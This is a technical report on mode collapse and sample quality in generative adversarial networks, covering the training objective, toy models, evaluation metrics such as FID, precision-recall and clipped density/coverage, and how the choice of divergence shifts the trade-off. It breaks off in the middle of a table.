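# Mode coverage and sample quality in GANs, and what ensembles of discriminators do for them

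## GANs, modes and mode collapse

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can produce new examples resembling a given dataset, usually of images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to make samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

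Diffusion and related models, which build an image over many steps, have replaced GANs as the leading image generators. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still find GANs useful where speed matters, since a GAN needs only a single pass. The gap in image quality can be small. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) trained a GAN from scratch that scored 1.56 on a standard ImageNet test where lower is better, against 1.13 for the best many-step diffusion model in their comparison.

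A GAN can fail by leaving out part of the data, or by producing samples that resemble nothing in the data. Remedies for one failure often make the other worse. Since 2016, some researchers have proposed reducing both by giving one generator feedback from several discriminators. This report is about whether that works.

### How a GAN trains

The generator G takes as input a vector z of random numbers drawn from a simple fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian. In the basic design G is deterministic, so all the variety in its output comes from z. The outputs G(z) for randomly drawn z follow a distribution, p_G, and training aims to make p_G match the data distribution, p_data. Neither distribution has a known formula, so training relies entirely on samples.

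A round of training in the algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues has two parts:

1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors and an equally small batch of real examples. Change the discriminator's weights a little so that its scores rise on the real examples and fall on the generated ones. Do this k times (they used k = 1, the cheapest choice).
2. Draw fresh noise and hold the discriminator fixed. Change the generator's weights a little so that the scores of its samples rise.

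In the second part, the gradient passes back through the discriminator to the generator. For each generated image, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out that the generator's loss does not refer directly to the training data, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. A feature of the data that does not affect the discriminator's scores therefore cannot influence the generator, which makes the discriminator a plausible cause when the generator misses something.

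The original objective puts both parts into one formula:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples x and the second is over noise z. The discriminator's updates increase V and the generator's decrease it, so the two play a minimax game in which G minimises the maximum of V over D.

It is possible to work out the best discriminator for any fixed generator. At a single point x, the contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)). An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b), so

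optimal D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

The score is ½ where real and generated samples are equally common, 1 where only real ones occur, and 0 where only generated ones do. A good discriminator therefore estimates a ratio of densities at each point.

Putting this discriminator back into V leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_G)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of p_data and p_G from their equal mixture, m = ½(p_data + p_G). The KL divergence of a distribution p from m is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The JSD is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the game has exactly one solution, with p_G equal to p_data and every score equal to ½. At that solution the generator omits nothing and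 produces no bad samples.

This guarantee does not hold for real GANs. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and that each update changes p_G itself. In practice, the updates change network weights, and Goodfellow notes that the convexity the proof relies on then no longer holds. An imperfect discriminator causes another problem, which *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016) uses as motivation. V is then only a lower bound on the quantity in the proof, so a weak discriminator makes the generator look closer to the data than it is.

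Practitioners also change the generator's half of the objective. Early in training, the generated samples are poor and the discriminator gives them scores close to 0, where log(1 − D) provides little gradient. If the discriminator ends with the usual sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the sigmoid's input has size D. A sample with a score of 0.01 therefore gives a slope of size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimising −log D(G(z)) instead, whose slope has size 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same sample. This non-saturating loss has the same fixed point as the original, but the two networks no longer play a zero-sum game, and Goodfellow describes its motivation as heuristic. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) still uses it, to turn large text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators.

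Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that this change of loss also encourages the generator to leave out parts of the data, because it introduces the reverse KL divergence, which penalises implausible samples far more than missing ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the choice of divergence.

### Modes, and how a generator loses them

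A mode is a region where the data are concentrated. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits is a mode. In artificial two-dimensional datasets made of clusters of points, each cluster is a mode. Mode collapse occurs when the generator produces only some of the modes, or little variety within them.

Cohen and Giryes reproduce a training run in which the generator draws only the digit 6, so nine of the ten modes are missing. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) contrasts this inter-mode collapse with intra-mode collapse, where all ten digits appear but each in only a few styles of handwriting. A classifier that counts digits would detect only the inter-mode collapse. The distinction depends on how finely the data is divided, since both faults would count as missing modes if each style of handwriting were its own mode.

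Total collapse onto one image is unusual. Goodfellow reports that partial collapse is the common form, such as when a generator's pictures share colours or textures, or show one dog from several angles. A decade later, *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still treats mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training.

Two-dimensional data show both faults. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of Gaussian clusters and measured precision (roughly, the share of generated samples that look real) and recall (the share of the data that the generator covers). A plain GAN had a precision of 0.992 but a recall of only 0.184. When they added a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real examples, the generator found the clusters, but its samples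 bunched so tightly inside each one that recall rose only to 0.267.

Combining the penalty with an extra loss on the generator raised recall to 0.957, with precision still at 0.969. That loss rewards the generator when a helper network can tell which noise vector produced which sample, which is hard if many vectors lead to the same output. The data are very simple, but the system had only one discriminator, and anyone arguing that good coverage requires several has to account for results like this.

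Mode collapse can happen even though the only solution of the game is a perfect match, partly because the generator's loss treats each sample separately. The loss for G(z) depends only on that sample's score, so a thousand copies of one convincing image have the same loss as a thousand different images that are equally convincing. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to map every z to the single point with the highest score.

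Once the generator's samples pile up at one point, the discriminator's updates lower the score there. Ideally the generator would then spread its samples out, but often they all move to another mode. Goodfellow shows a run on a ring of Gaussian clusters in which the generator produces one cluster at a time and cycles among them as the discriminator learns to reject each one.

Goodfellow suggests that collapse may come from the order of the two optimisations. In theory, training finds the minimum over G of the maximum over D, so the generator faces a discriminator that has already responded to it. If the order is reversed, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to put all its samples on one point. Gradient updates that alternate between the two networks, or change both at once, do not clearly favour either order. This seems the most natural explanation of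 the cycling, but it is less helpful in explaining why a generator settles down and permanently omits a few modes.

### Coverage, quality and two toy models

From here on, coverage means how much of the data distribution the generator can produce, and quality means how much of its output could pass as real data. Both have formal definitions, but two very small examples are enough to explain the ideas.

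Suppose half of the data lie in region A and half in region B. Everywhere else is junk, where no real data occur. Model M, for missing, puts all its samples on A. Model J, for junk, puts a quarter on A, a quarter on B and half on junk.

| | On A | On B | On junk | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ½ | ½ | 0 | – | – |
| Model M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Model J | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

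M has perfect quality and half the coverage, and J has the reverse. The models treat modes A and B as single units, so they can represent a missing mode but not low variety within a mode.

Under the original GAN objective with an optimal discriminator, a generator that leaves out half the data is as bad as one whose output is half junk. In both cases the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data is 0.216 (with natural logarithms, on a scale from 0 to 0.693).

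The feedback that reaches the generator is much less even-handed, because it reflects bad samples directly and omissions at best indirectly. Against M, the optimal discriminator gives a score of ⅓ on A, where M produces too much, and 1 on B, where it produces nothing. The score on B would show what M is missing, but the generator's loss averages over the generator's own samples, and M has none on B, so that score never enters the loss. M's updates depend only on the slope of the score around A, which need not point towards B if the two regions are far apart. Against J, the optimal discriminator gives ⅔ on both A and B and 0 on junk. Half of J's samples land on junk, so that score of 0 enters the loss directly.

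### The case for several discriminators

The claim examined here is that using several discriminators can improve both coverage and quality. In the toy models, they would have to move M towards B without making it produce junk between the modes, and remove J's junk without making it lose A or B. *Dropout-GAN* (2018) makes nearly this claim. Its generator learns from a changing selection of discriminators. In a comparison on toy data, the version with eight discriminators covered every mode and produced far fewer samples outside the real modes than rival methods that also modify the discriminator.

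The argument about coverage appears in *Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016), which trains several GANs side by side and swaps their discriminators. Different discriminators may be good at rejecting samples from different modes. A generator that fools one discriminator with samples from a single mode is unlikely to fool all the others with them, and using more discriminators, and more varied ones, makes this even less likely. *Domain Partitioning Network* (2019) takes the idea further by giving each discriminator its own mode, so that each one draws the generator to a different part of the data.

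Using several discriminators may also improve sample quality. Durugkar and colleagues consider a generator whose loss comes from whichever discriminator currently best separates real from generated samples, so its samples have to hold up against all of them. Training a discriminator can get stuck short of the optimum, so the best of several should also come closer to it than a single one would. Durugkar and colleagues caution that the discriminators alter the course of the game during training, so the best of several is not guaranteed to exceed what one would have reached alone. By 2020 the approach was established enough that *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gui, Sun and colleagues) listed multi-discriminator learning as its own type of GAN.

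Both arguments hold only if the discriminators differ. If they all compute the same function, the mean or maximum of their losses equals the loss of any one of them. By the theory above, there is only one optimal discriminator for a given generator, so perfect discriminators with the same data and objective would agree on every sample. If an ensemble does better than a single network, the gain has to come from the ways its members fall short of that optimum, or from giving them different data, inputs or objectives. Durugkar and colleagues varied the depth of their discriminators and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to keep them different.

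## Measuring coverage and quality separately

Researchers need separate measures of coverage and quality to tell whether using several discriminators improves both. The two scores GAN papers report most often, the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance, each combine coverage and quality into one number.

### The Inception score and FID

The Inception score (IS) comes from Inception, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. For each generated image x, the classifier gives a probability to every label y. A recognisable image should produce a confident prediction p(y|x), and a varied set of images should produce a broad average prediction p(y). The score is high when both hold:

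IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) ] )

The formula averages over generated images and uses no real data, so a generator that repeated one perfect image for each label would get the top score.

The toy models M and J from the previous section show how the score mixes the two failures. Suppose a classifier labels samples from regions A and B with full confidence and splits its probability evenly between the two labels on junk. The real data then score 2. Model M, which puts everything on A, scores 1, the lowest possible value. Model J, whose output is half junk, scores 1.41. A third model, U (for uneven), makes no junk but puts 0.89 of its samples on A and only 0.11 on B. It also scores 1.41, although its fault is uneven coverage and J's is poor sample quality.

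The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) does use real data. It takes the activations of a layer inside the Inception network for real and generated images, summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes a distance between the two Gaussians with those values:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

In one dimension, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, and lower is better. If A is at −1, B at 1 and J's junk at 2.65, the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M has mean −1 and standard deviation 0, so its FID is 1 + 1 = 2. J has mean 1.32 and standard deviation 1.5, so its FID is 1.75 + 0.25, which is also 2. A broad Gaussian centred between A and B could reach an FID of 0 with almost no samples on either.

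The same confusion occurs with images. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) used five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as the real data. They compared these with sets of photographs from the first class alone, the first two classes, and so on up to all ten. The set with one class missing and the set with one extra class had similar FIDs. The IS generally rose with each added class, whether or not the real data included that class. They also found two GANs trained on MNIST digits that both had an FID of 49, although one produced clear images of only some of the ten digits and the other produced poor images of all ten.

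### Precision-recall curves

Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single score with a curve. Write p for the data distribution and q for the model's, and suppose that both contain some common part, a distribution μ:

p = βμ + (1 − β)ν_p

q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_q

The remainder ν_p is data that the model misses, so β is the recall. The remainder ν_q is output that the data do not account for, so α is the precision. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, and the curve consists of the best pairs.

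To find them, fix the ratio λ = α/β. Neither distribution can contain more of μ than it has at any point, so βμ(x) ≤ p(x) and αμ(x) ≤ q(x). Dividing the second inequality by λ gives βμ(x) ≤ q(x)/λ. Therefore βμ(x) is at most the smaller of p(x) and q(x)/λ. Since μ integrates to 1, integrating both sides gives the largest possible recall, and multiplying by λ gives the precision:

precision α(λ) = ∫ min( λp(x), q(x) ) dx

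recall β(λ) = ∫ min( p(x), q(x)/λ ) dx

Sajjadi and colleagues proved this for distributions over finitely many outcomes, using sums instead of integrals. Verine, Pydi and colleagues use the continuous version in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (2023).

At the large-λ end of the curve, precision reaches its maximum, the share of the model's output that falls where there are any data at all. At the small-λ end, recall reaches its maximum, the share of the data that falls where the model produces anything at all. For the toy models:

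- M has α = min(λ/2, 1) and β = min(½, 1/λ). Its highest precision is 1 and its highest recall is ½.
- J has α = min(λ, ½) and β = min(1, 1/(2λ)). Its highest precision is ½ and its highest recall is 1.

The values at these ends match the quality and coverage found for M and J by inspection in the previous section. The middle of the curve, at λ = 1, does not distinguish the two models. Precision and recall there both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, another single-number measure, and this value is ½ for both models.

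U produces samples in both regions and nowhere else, so its maximum precision and maximum recall, at the ends of the curve, are both 1. Its imbalance appears only between the ends. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.61, and at full recall, precision is only 0.22.

To compare hundreds of models, Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two numbers. For precision P and recall R, the F-score with weight b is

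F_b = (1 + b²) · P·R / (b²·P + R)

A weight b above 1 favours recall, and one below 1 favours precision. They summarised recall by the highest F8 along the curve and precision by the highest F1/8. M has an F8 of 0.50 and an F1/8 of 0.98, and J has the reverse. U has an F8 of 0.95 and an F1/8 of 0.99, so the summary loses most of what the curve shows about proportions.

According to *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019), precision and recall are weighted sums of the two kinds of error made by an ideal real-or-fake classifier, which compares q(x)/p(x) with the threshold λ. The optimal discriminator of a GAN estimates the same ratio, so one could trace the whole precision-recall curve by moving the threshold on its score.

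With images, p and q are unknown, so Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the Inception features of real and generated images, sorted them into 20 clusters, and compared how many of each kind fell into each cluster. They evaluated seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), another kind of generative model, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with 100 settings for each model. The VAEs generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall, or both, which agreed with their reputation for blurry but varied output. The curve also reflected some variety within a mode. Of two GANs that drew only the digit 1, the one that sometimes tilted its strokes had slightly higher recall.

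### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

Clustering works badly when a generator packs many samples into a small region, which is exactly what a collapsed GAN does. The packed samples can form clusters of their own that contain no real images, and the estimated precision then falls even if every sample is good. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, avoided clusters and estimated only the two ends of the curve:

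1. Convert 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier.
2. Around each real vector, draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
4. For recall, swap the roles. Draw the spheres around generated images and count the share of real images inside them.

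They tested the method on four versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. The versions differed in training time and in how much truncation (restricting the generator's random input to typical values) had reduced variety. One version produced faces that were nearly all badly distorted, and another produced high-quality faces with less variety, yet their FIDs were almost equal. The clustering method rated both as essentially perfect, while nearest-neighbour precision was much lower for the distorted faces. With BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, the FID for lemons and broccoli was quite good although recall was very low. These classes vary little, so a generator can miss much of their variety and still get a good FID.

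An unusual real image is far from its neighbours, so it gets a huge sphere, and any bad sample that lands inside counts as realistic. Recall has the same problem because the generator's worst images can get huge spheres, and any real image inside one counts as covered. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) ranked StyleGAN samples by distance from their neighbours and gradually added the most remote ones, which were also more distorted. Recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, so adding worse images made coverage appear to improve.

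Even a perfect generator can have low precision and recall. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67. Recall also depends little on how the generated samples are divided among modes. In a test with ten modes, they moved generated samples from nine of the modes to the tenth, and recall did not reflect the change until about 90% of the samples were in the tenth.

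The spheres grow when there are fewer points, because each point's neighbours are farther away. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the effect of sample size weak and comparable to its effect on FID, but they kept to 50,000 images.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the spheres around real images. With k the number of neighbours, n real samples and m generated ones:

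density = (1/(k·m)) × the total number of times a generated sample falls inside a real sample's sphere

coverage = the share of real samples whose sphere contains at least one generated sample

A generated sample in a crowded part of the data falls inside many spheres and adds a lot to density, while one that lies only in an outlier's oversized sphere adds 1/k. Coverage is also less sensitive to outliers, because an unusual generated image no longer has its own sphere. In the StyleGAN test, adding remote samples raised coverage by less than 2%.

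It is possible to calculate what a perfect generator should score. Expected density is 1. For coverage, take a real sample and pool all the other samples, real and generated, by distance. The sphere is empty of generated samples only if the k nearest are all real. With equally many of both kinds, each is real with probability about ½, so

expected coverage ≈ 1 − 1/2^k

For k = 5, the expected coverage of a perfect generator is 0.969. In the 64-dimensional test, density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97. The exact formula for expected coverage depends on the sizes of both samples but not on the kind of data. With half as many generated samples as real ones, a perfect generator would score only about 0.87. Coverage figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same k and the same ratio of sample sizes.

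The choice of features also affects the scores. For a GAN that drew good MNIST digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 with ImageNet features and 0.491 with features from a network with random weights. ImageNet features also complicate FID comparisons with GANs whose discriminators use ImageNet-pretrained networks.

Density, coverage and the earlier nearest-neighbour scores mainly describe the ends of the precision-recall curve. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, unified most of these scores in one framework and recovered entire curves from them.

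### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Density has no upper limit, so good samples can offset bad ones in the average. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with k = 2 and three generated samples. Two lie inside three spheres each and score 3/2, while the third is far from all the data and scores 0. The average is 1, a perfect score. Capping each sample's score at 1 lowers the average to ⅔, which is the fraction of samples that are good.

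Clipped Density applies this cap and also shrinks every sphere larger than the median to the median radius. It then divides the result by the score real images get when compared with each other, and caps the final value at 1. Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples inside each real sample's sphere, divides by k and caps the result at 1. It keeps the spheres at full size so that each holds the same number of real samples. A final correction makes the score fall linearly as bad samples replace good ones, so a set that is 30% noise and 70% real samples should score 0.7.

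Published GANs can have a Clipped Density far lower than their density. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP, a GAN trained with a gradient penalty, has a density of 1.74 and a Clipped Density of 0.01. For ResFlow, which is not a GAN, the two scores are 2.47 and 0.00. Salvy and colleagues traced ResFlow's high density to outliers among the real images. Four unusual photographs, including a ship in near-uniform grey and a cat on a background of its own colour, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images inside its sphere, while 48,373 real images had none.

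The table below gives the results for the toy models. The results assume k = 5, large samples of equal size, junk far from the data, and the right variety within each mode a model produces.

| | Perfect model | M | J | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception score | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| FID | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Highest precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
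| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Clipped Density | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clipped Coverage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Clipped Coverage is the most sensitive of the coverage measures to U's lopsided proportions. But it gives M and J the same score, because J's junk samples leave fewer samples in the modes. Salvy and colleagues defend this behaviour as correct for a measure that compares densities. A low score therefore need not indicate missing modes, and Clipped Coverage has to be read alongside Clipped Density.

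As the sample size n grows, the standard deviation of both clipped scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It was below 0.01 with 50,000 images. However, when Salvy and colleagues tested their metrics with sanity checks that Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar had published in 2025, both clipped scores failed the check that varies the sample size, as did every other metric in the comparison.

### Counting modes

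On artificial data, researchers know where the modes are and can count how many the generator captures. Much of the evidence for multi-discriminator GANs comes from such counts. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) describe a typical procedure for two standard tests, a ring of eight Gaussian clusters and a five-by-five grid of them. They drew 2,500 samples from the generator and called a sample high quality if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre. They counted a mode as captured if it was the nearest mode to at least one high-quality sample.

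Both numbers are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. On the ring, a plain GAN put all its samples on one cluster, and 99.3% of them were high quality. Real data would score slightly lower, since about 1.1% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies beyond three standard deviations. On the grid, Unrolled GAN captured 23.6 modes on average, but only 16% of its samples were high quality. It had scattered them so widely that some landed near almost every centre.

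The single-hit rule makes a full count easy to reach. A generator could put 99.3% of its samples on one cluster of the ring and 0.1% on each of the other seven, when each cluster should get 12.5%. With 2,500 samples, each of those seven would have a 92% chance of at least one hit, so the generator would capture 7.4 of the 8 modes on average. A claim to have covered every mode, such as the one for *Dropout-GAN* with eight discriminators, therefore does not establish that the proportions are right.

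Some papers measure coverage more strictly. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) counts a mode only if it receives at least 1% of an equal share of the samples, which is still lenient. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) reports the percentage of samples in each mode. On Gaussian clusters, the original minimax loss matched the data's percentages much more closely than the non-saturating loss did. Counting modes would partly hide this difference.

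Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. *The Bures Metric for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses a ring of radius 2.5 with clusters of standard deviation 0.01, so neighbouring centres are about 190 standard deviations apart. A plain GAN captured 7.4 of the 8 modes on average in that paper, but only one in the tests by Srivastava and colleagues. VEEGAN, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced, captured all eight in both papers, but its share of high-quality samples was 52.9% in their paper and 29% in the 2020 paper. A weak baseline can make any new method look good, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a plain GAN recovers all 25 modes of the grid with some settings.

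Stacked MNIST applies the idea to images. Each image combines three random MNIST digits, one per colour channel, and each of the 1,000 possible triples counts as a mode. In the usual test, which *PacGAN* (2017) also follows, a digit classifier labels each channel of 26,000 generated images. The results are the number of distinct triples that appear and the KL divergence of their frequencies from a uniform distribution.

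With 26 samples expected per mode, a perfect generator would almost certainly hit all 1,000. The KL divergence also reflects the proportions of the modes, which the count does not. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, captured 99 modes with a divergence of 3.4. An even spread over 99 modes would have given 2.3, and 3.4 corresponds to an even spread over only 33, so most of the 99 modes must have been rare. Srivastava and colleagues call the divergence a measure of quality, but it depends only on the classifier's labels, so a smudge labeled as a 7 counts as a 7.

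### The birthday-paradox test

Photographs have no list of modes to count. Srivastava and colleagues point out that even a single CIFAR-10 class is too varied to treat as one mode. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead estimated how many distinct images a generator can produce. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, duplicates in a small batch of images suggest that the generator can produce only a limited number of distinct images.

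In the test, the generator produces a batch of images, a program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and a person judges whether any pair shows essentially the same picture. Repeating this with different batch sizes gives the size at which half the batches contain a duplicate.

If some set of N images accounts for a share ρ of the generator's output, Arora and Zhang bound the chance of a duplicate among s samples by

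P(duplicate) ≥ 1 − exp( −s²ρ / (2N) )

Counting pairs suggests that the exponent should contain ρ² instead of ρ, but this hardly matters when ρ is close to 1. Setting the probability to ½ and ρ to 1 gives N ≈ 0.72·s², which Arora and Zhang round to s².

For DCGAN trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates. That implies the model produces at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. A three-component mixture version did no better. ALI, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for ships and birds. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised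 the data.

The test can mislead in both directions. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and endless different ones otherwise would fail with a batch of 20. A generator that produced endless variations on a single mode, or endless varied but poor images, would pass. The test also requires sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not decide whether two blurry VAE faces were the same. Missed duplicates make a generator look more diverse than it is, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper limits.

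Arora and Zhang also varied only the size of the discriminator. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but it matters for ensembles because eight discriminators have eight times the parameters of one. If an ensemble improves coverage, some of the gain may come from the extra capacity, which a single larger discriminator would also provide.

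## Why coverage and quality compete

The data distribution has full coverage and full quality, so the two goals are compatible in principle. A generator that cannot match the data must fall short on coverage, quality, or both. The training objective, the course of training, and the method of sampling from the finished generator all influence where it falls short. Extra discriminators can change the objective and the course of training, but not the sampling, because the discriminator is no longer used by then.

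### Objectives that penalise different errors

Write p for the data distribution and q for the generator's. The KL divergence has two directions:

forward KL = average of log( p(x)/q(x) ) over real data

reverse KL = average of log( q(x)/p(x) ) over generated samples

Forward KL is infinite if the generator never produces some part of the data, because the generator's density q is zero there. Reverse KL is infinite if the generator produces samples where the data density p is zero.

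Model M puts all its samples on A and none on B, where half the data lie, so its forward KL is infinite. Its reverse KL is only 0.693 (log 2), because M produces A just twice as often as it should. Model J produces A and B half as often as it should, which gives a forward KL of 0.693. Its reverse KL is infinite because half its samples are junk. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares p and q with their mixture, which is zero only where both are zero. It is 0.216 for both models.

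All three divergences are zero when q equals p, so the choice between them matters only if the generator cannot match the data. Goodfellow illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to data that form two clusters. Suppose the clusters are centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred between the clusters | 0.46 | 0.94 |
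| Narrow, on one cluster | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is lowest for the wide Gaussian (standard deviation 3.16). It covers both clusters, but about a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. Reverse KL is lowest for a narrow Gaussian on either cluster, which produces good samples but misses half the data. D2GAN, which a later section covers, uses two discriminators to combine both directions of KL.

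Verine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2023), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Precision-Recall Divergence*, make the same point about normalizing flows, generative models whose network must be invertible. This restriction usually prevents a flow from matching the data exactly, so the choice of divergence strongly affects the result. GAN generators need not be invertible, but a network of limited size is also unlikely to match a large set of photographs exactly.

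### An objective for each point on the precision-recall curve

Verine and colleagues turned the precision-recall curve from the previous section into a family of training objectives. They started from f-divergences, which have the form

D_f = average of f( p(x)/q(x) ) over generated samples

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Forward KL uses f(u) = u log u and reverse KL uses f(u) = −log u. The PR-divergence uses

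f_λ(u) = max(λu, 1) − max(λ, 1)

with λ the ratio of precision to recall, as before. Averaging max(λp/q, 1) over generated samples gives the integral of max(λp, q). The larger of two numbers is their sum minus the smaller, and the integral of min(λp, q) is the precision α(λ). The integral of max(λp, q) is therefore λ + 1 − α(λ), and

PR-divergence = λ + 1 − α(λ) − max(λ, 1) = min(λ, 1) − α(λ)

Minimising this divergence maximises both the precision α(λ) and the recall α(λ)/λ at that λ. A low λ favours coverage, and a high λ favours quality. At λ = ½, the PR-divergence is 0.25 for M and 0 for J. The two models tie at λ = 1, and at λ = 2 the divergence is 0 for M and 0.5 for J.

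Every other f-divergence is a weighted sum of PR-divergences. The weight on each λ is f''(1/λ)/λ³, where f'' is the second derivative of f. This gives 1/λ² for forward KL and 1/λ for reverse KL, so forward KL puts relatively more weight on the recall end of the curve. For example, the toy model M has a PR-divergence of λ/2 when λ is small. The weighted value is 1/(2λ) for forward KL, which gives an infinite sum down to λ = 0, and ½ for reverse KL, which gives a finite one.

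Training a GAN directly on a PR-divergence works badly because the optimal discriminator takes only two values, so it is flat almost everywhere and gives the generator very little gradient. Verine and colleagues instead trained the discriminator with a smoother divergence, used its output to estimate p/q, and put the estimate into f_λ to get the generator's loss.

They tested this on normalizing flows before GANs. On two-dimensional clusters, a higher λ gave higher precision. With GLOW, a flow for images, raising λ on MNIST made the digits clearer, but the model concentrated on 0, 1, 6, 7 and 9. On Fashion-MNIST it concentrated on trousers. They then trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10, with these results:

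| Training objective | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN's usual loss | 86.5 | 65.7 | 13.4 |
| λ = 0.1 | 81.8 | 74.6 | 11.6 |
| λ = 1 | 83.0 | 69.4 | 14.0 |
| λ = 2 | 84.9 | 59.8 | 16.9 |
| λ = 10 | 84.1 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| λ = 20 | 90.0 | 21.8 | 67.0 |

Recall depends strongly on λ, and the models with a high λ stopped gaining recall early in training. Precision depends on it much less. It stayed between 81% and 85% for every λ up to 10, lower than with the usual loss, and reached 90% only at λ = 20. The model with λ = 10 had both lower precision and lower recall than the usual BigGAN. Choosing a point on the trade-off evidently does not ensure that training finds the best model for that point.

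### The divergence behind the usual GAN loss

Most GANs replace the generator's original minimax loss with the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), to get stronger gradients. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that it also changes what the generator minimises. With an optimal discriminator, the gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of

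KL( ½p + ½q || p )

which they call the softened reverse KL. It is 0.131 for M and infinite for J, so the loss in common use is far from neutral between the two failures.

At a generated sample where p/q = u, the gradient of an f-divergence with respect to log(p/q) has strength u²f''(u). For the minimax loss, this strength is proportional to the score D, which is u/(1 + u) for an optimal discriminator. The non-saturating loss replaces D with 1 − D, which is 1/(1 + u). Its gradient strength is therefore the minimax strength divided by u, and its f'' is the minimax f'' divided by u.

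Since u corresponds to 1/λ in the weighting formula, switching to the non-saturating loss multiplies the weight on each point of the precision-recall curve by λ. This shifts weight from the recall end to the precision end. The same switch turns forward KL into reverse KL.

| Objective | Weight on λ | M | J |
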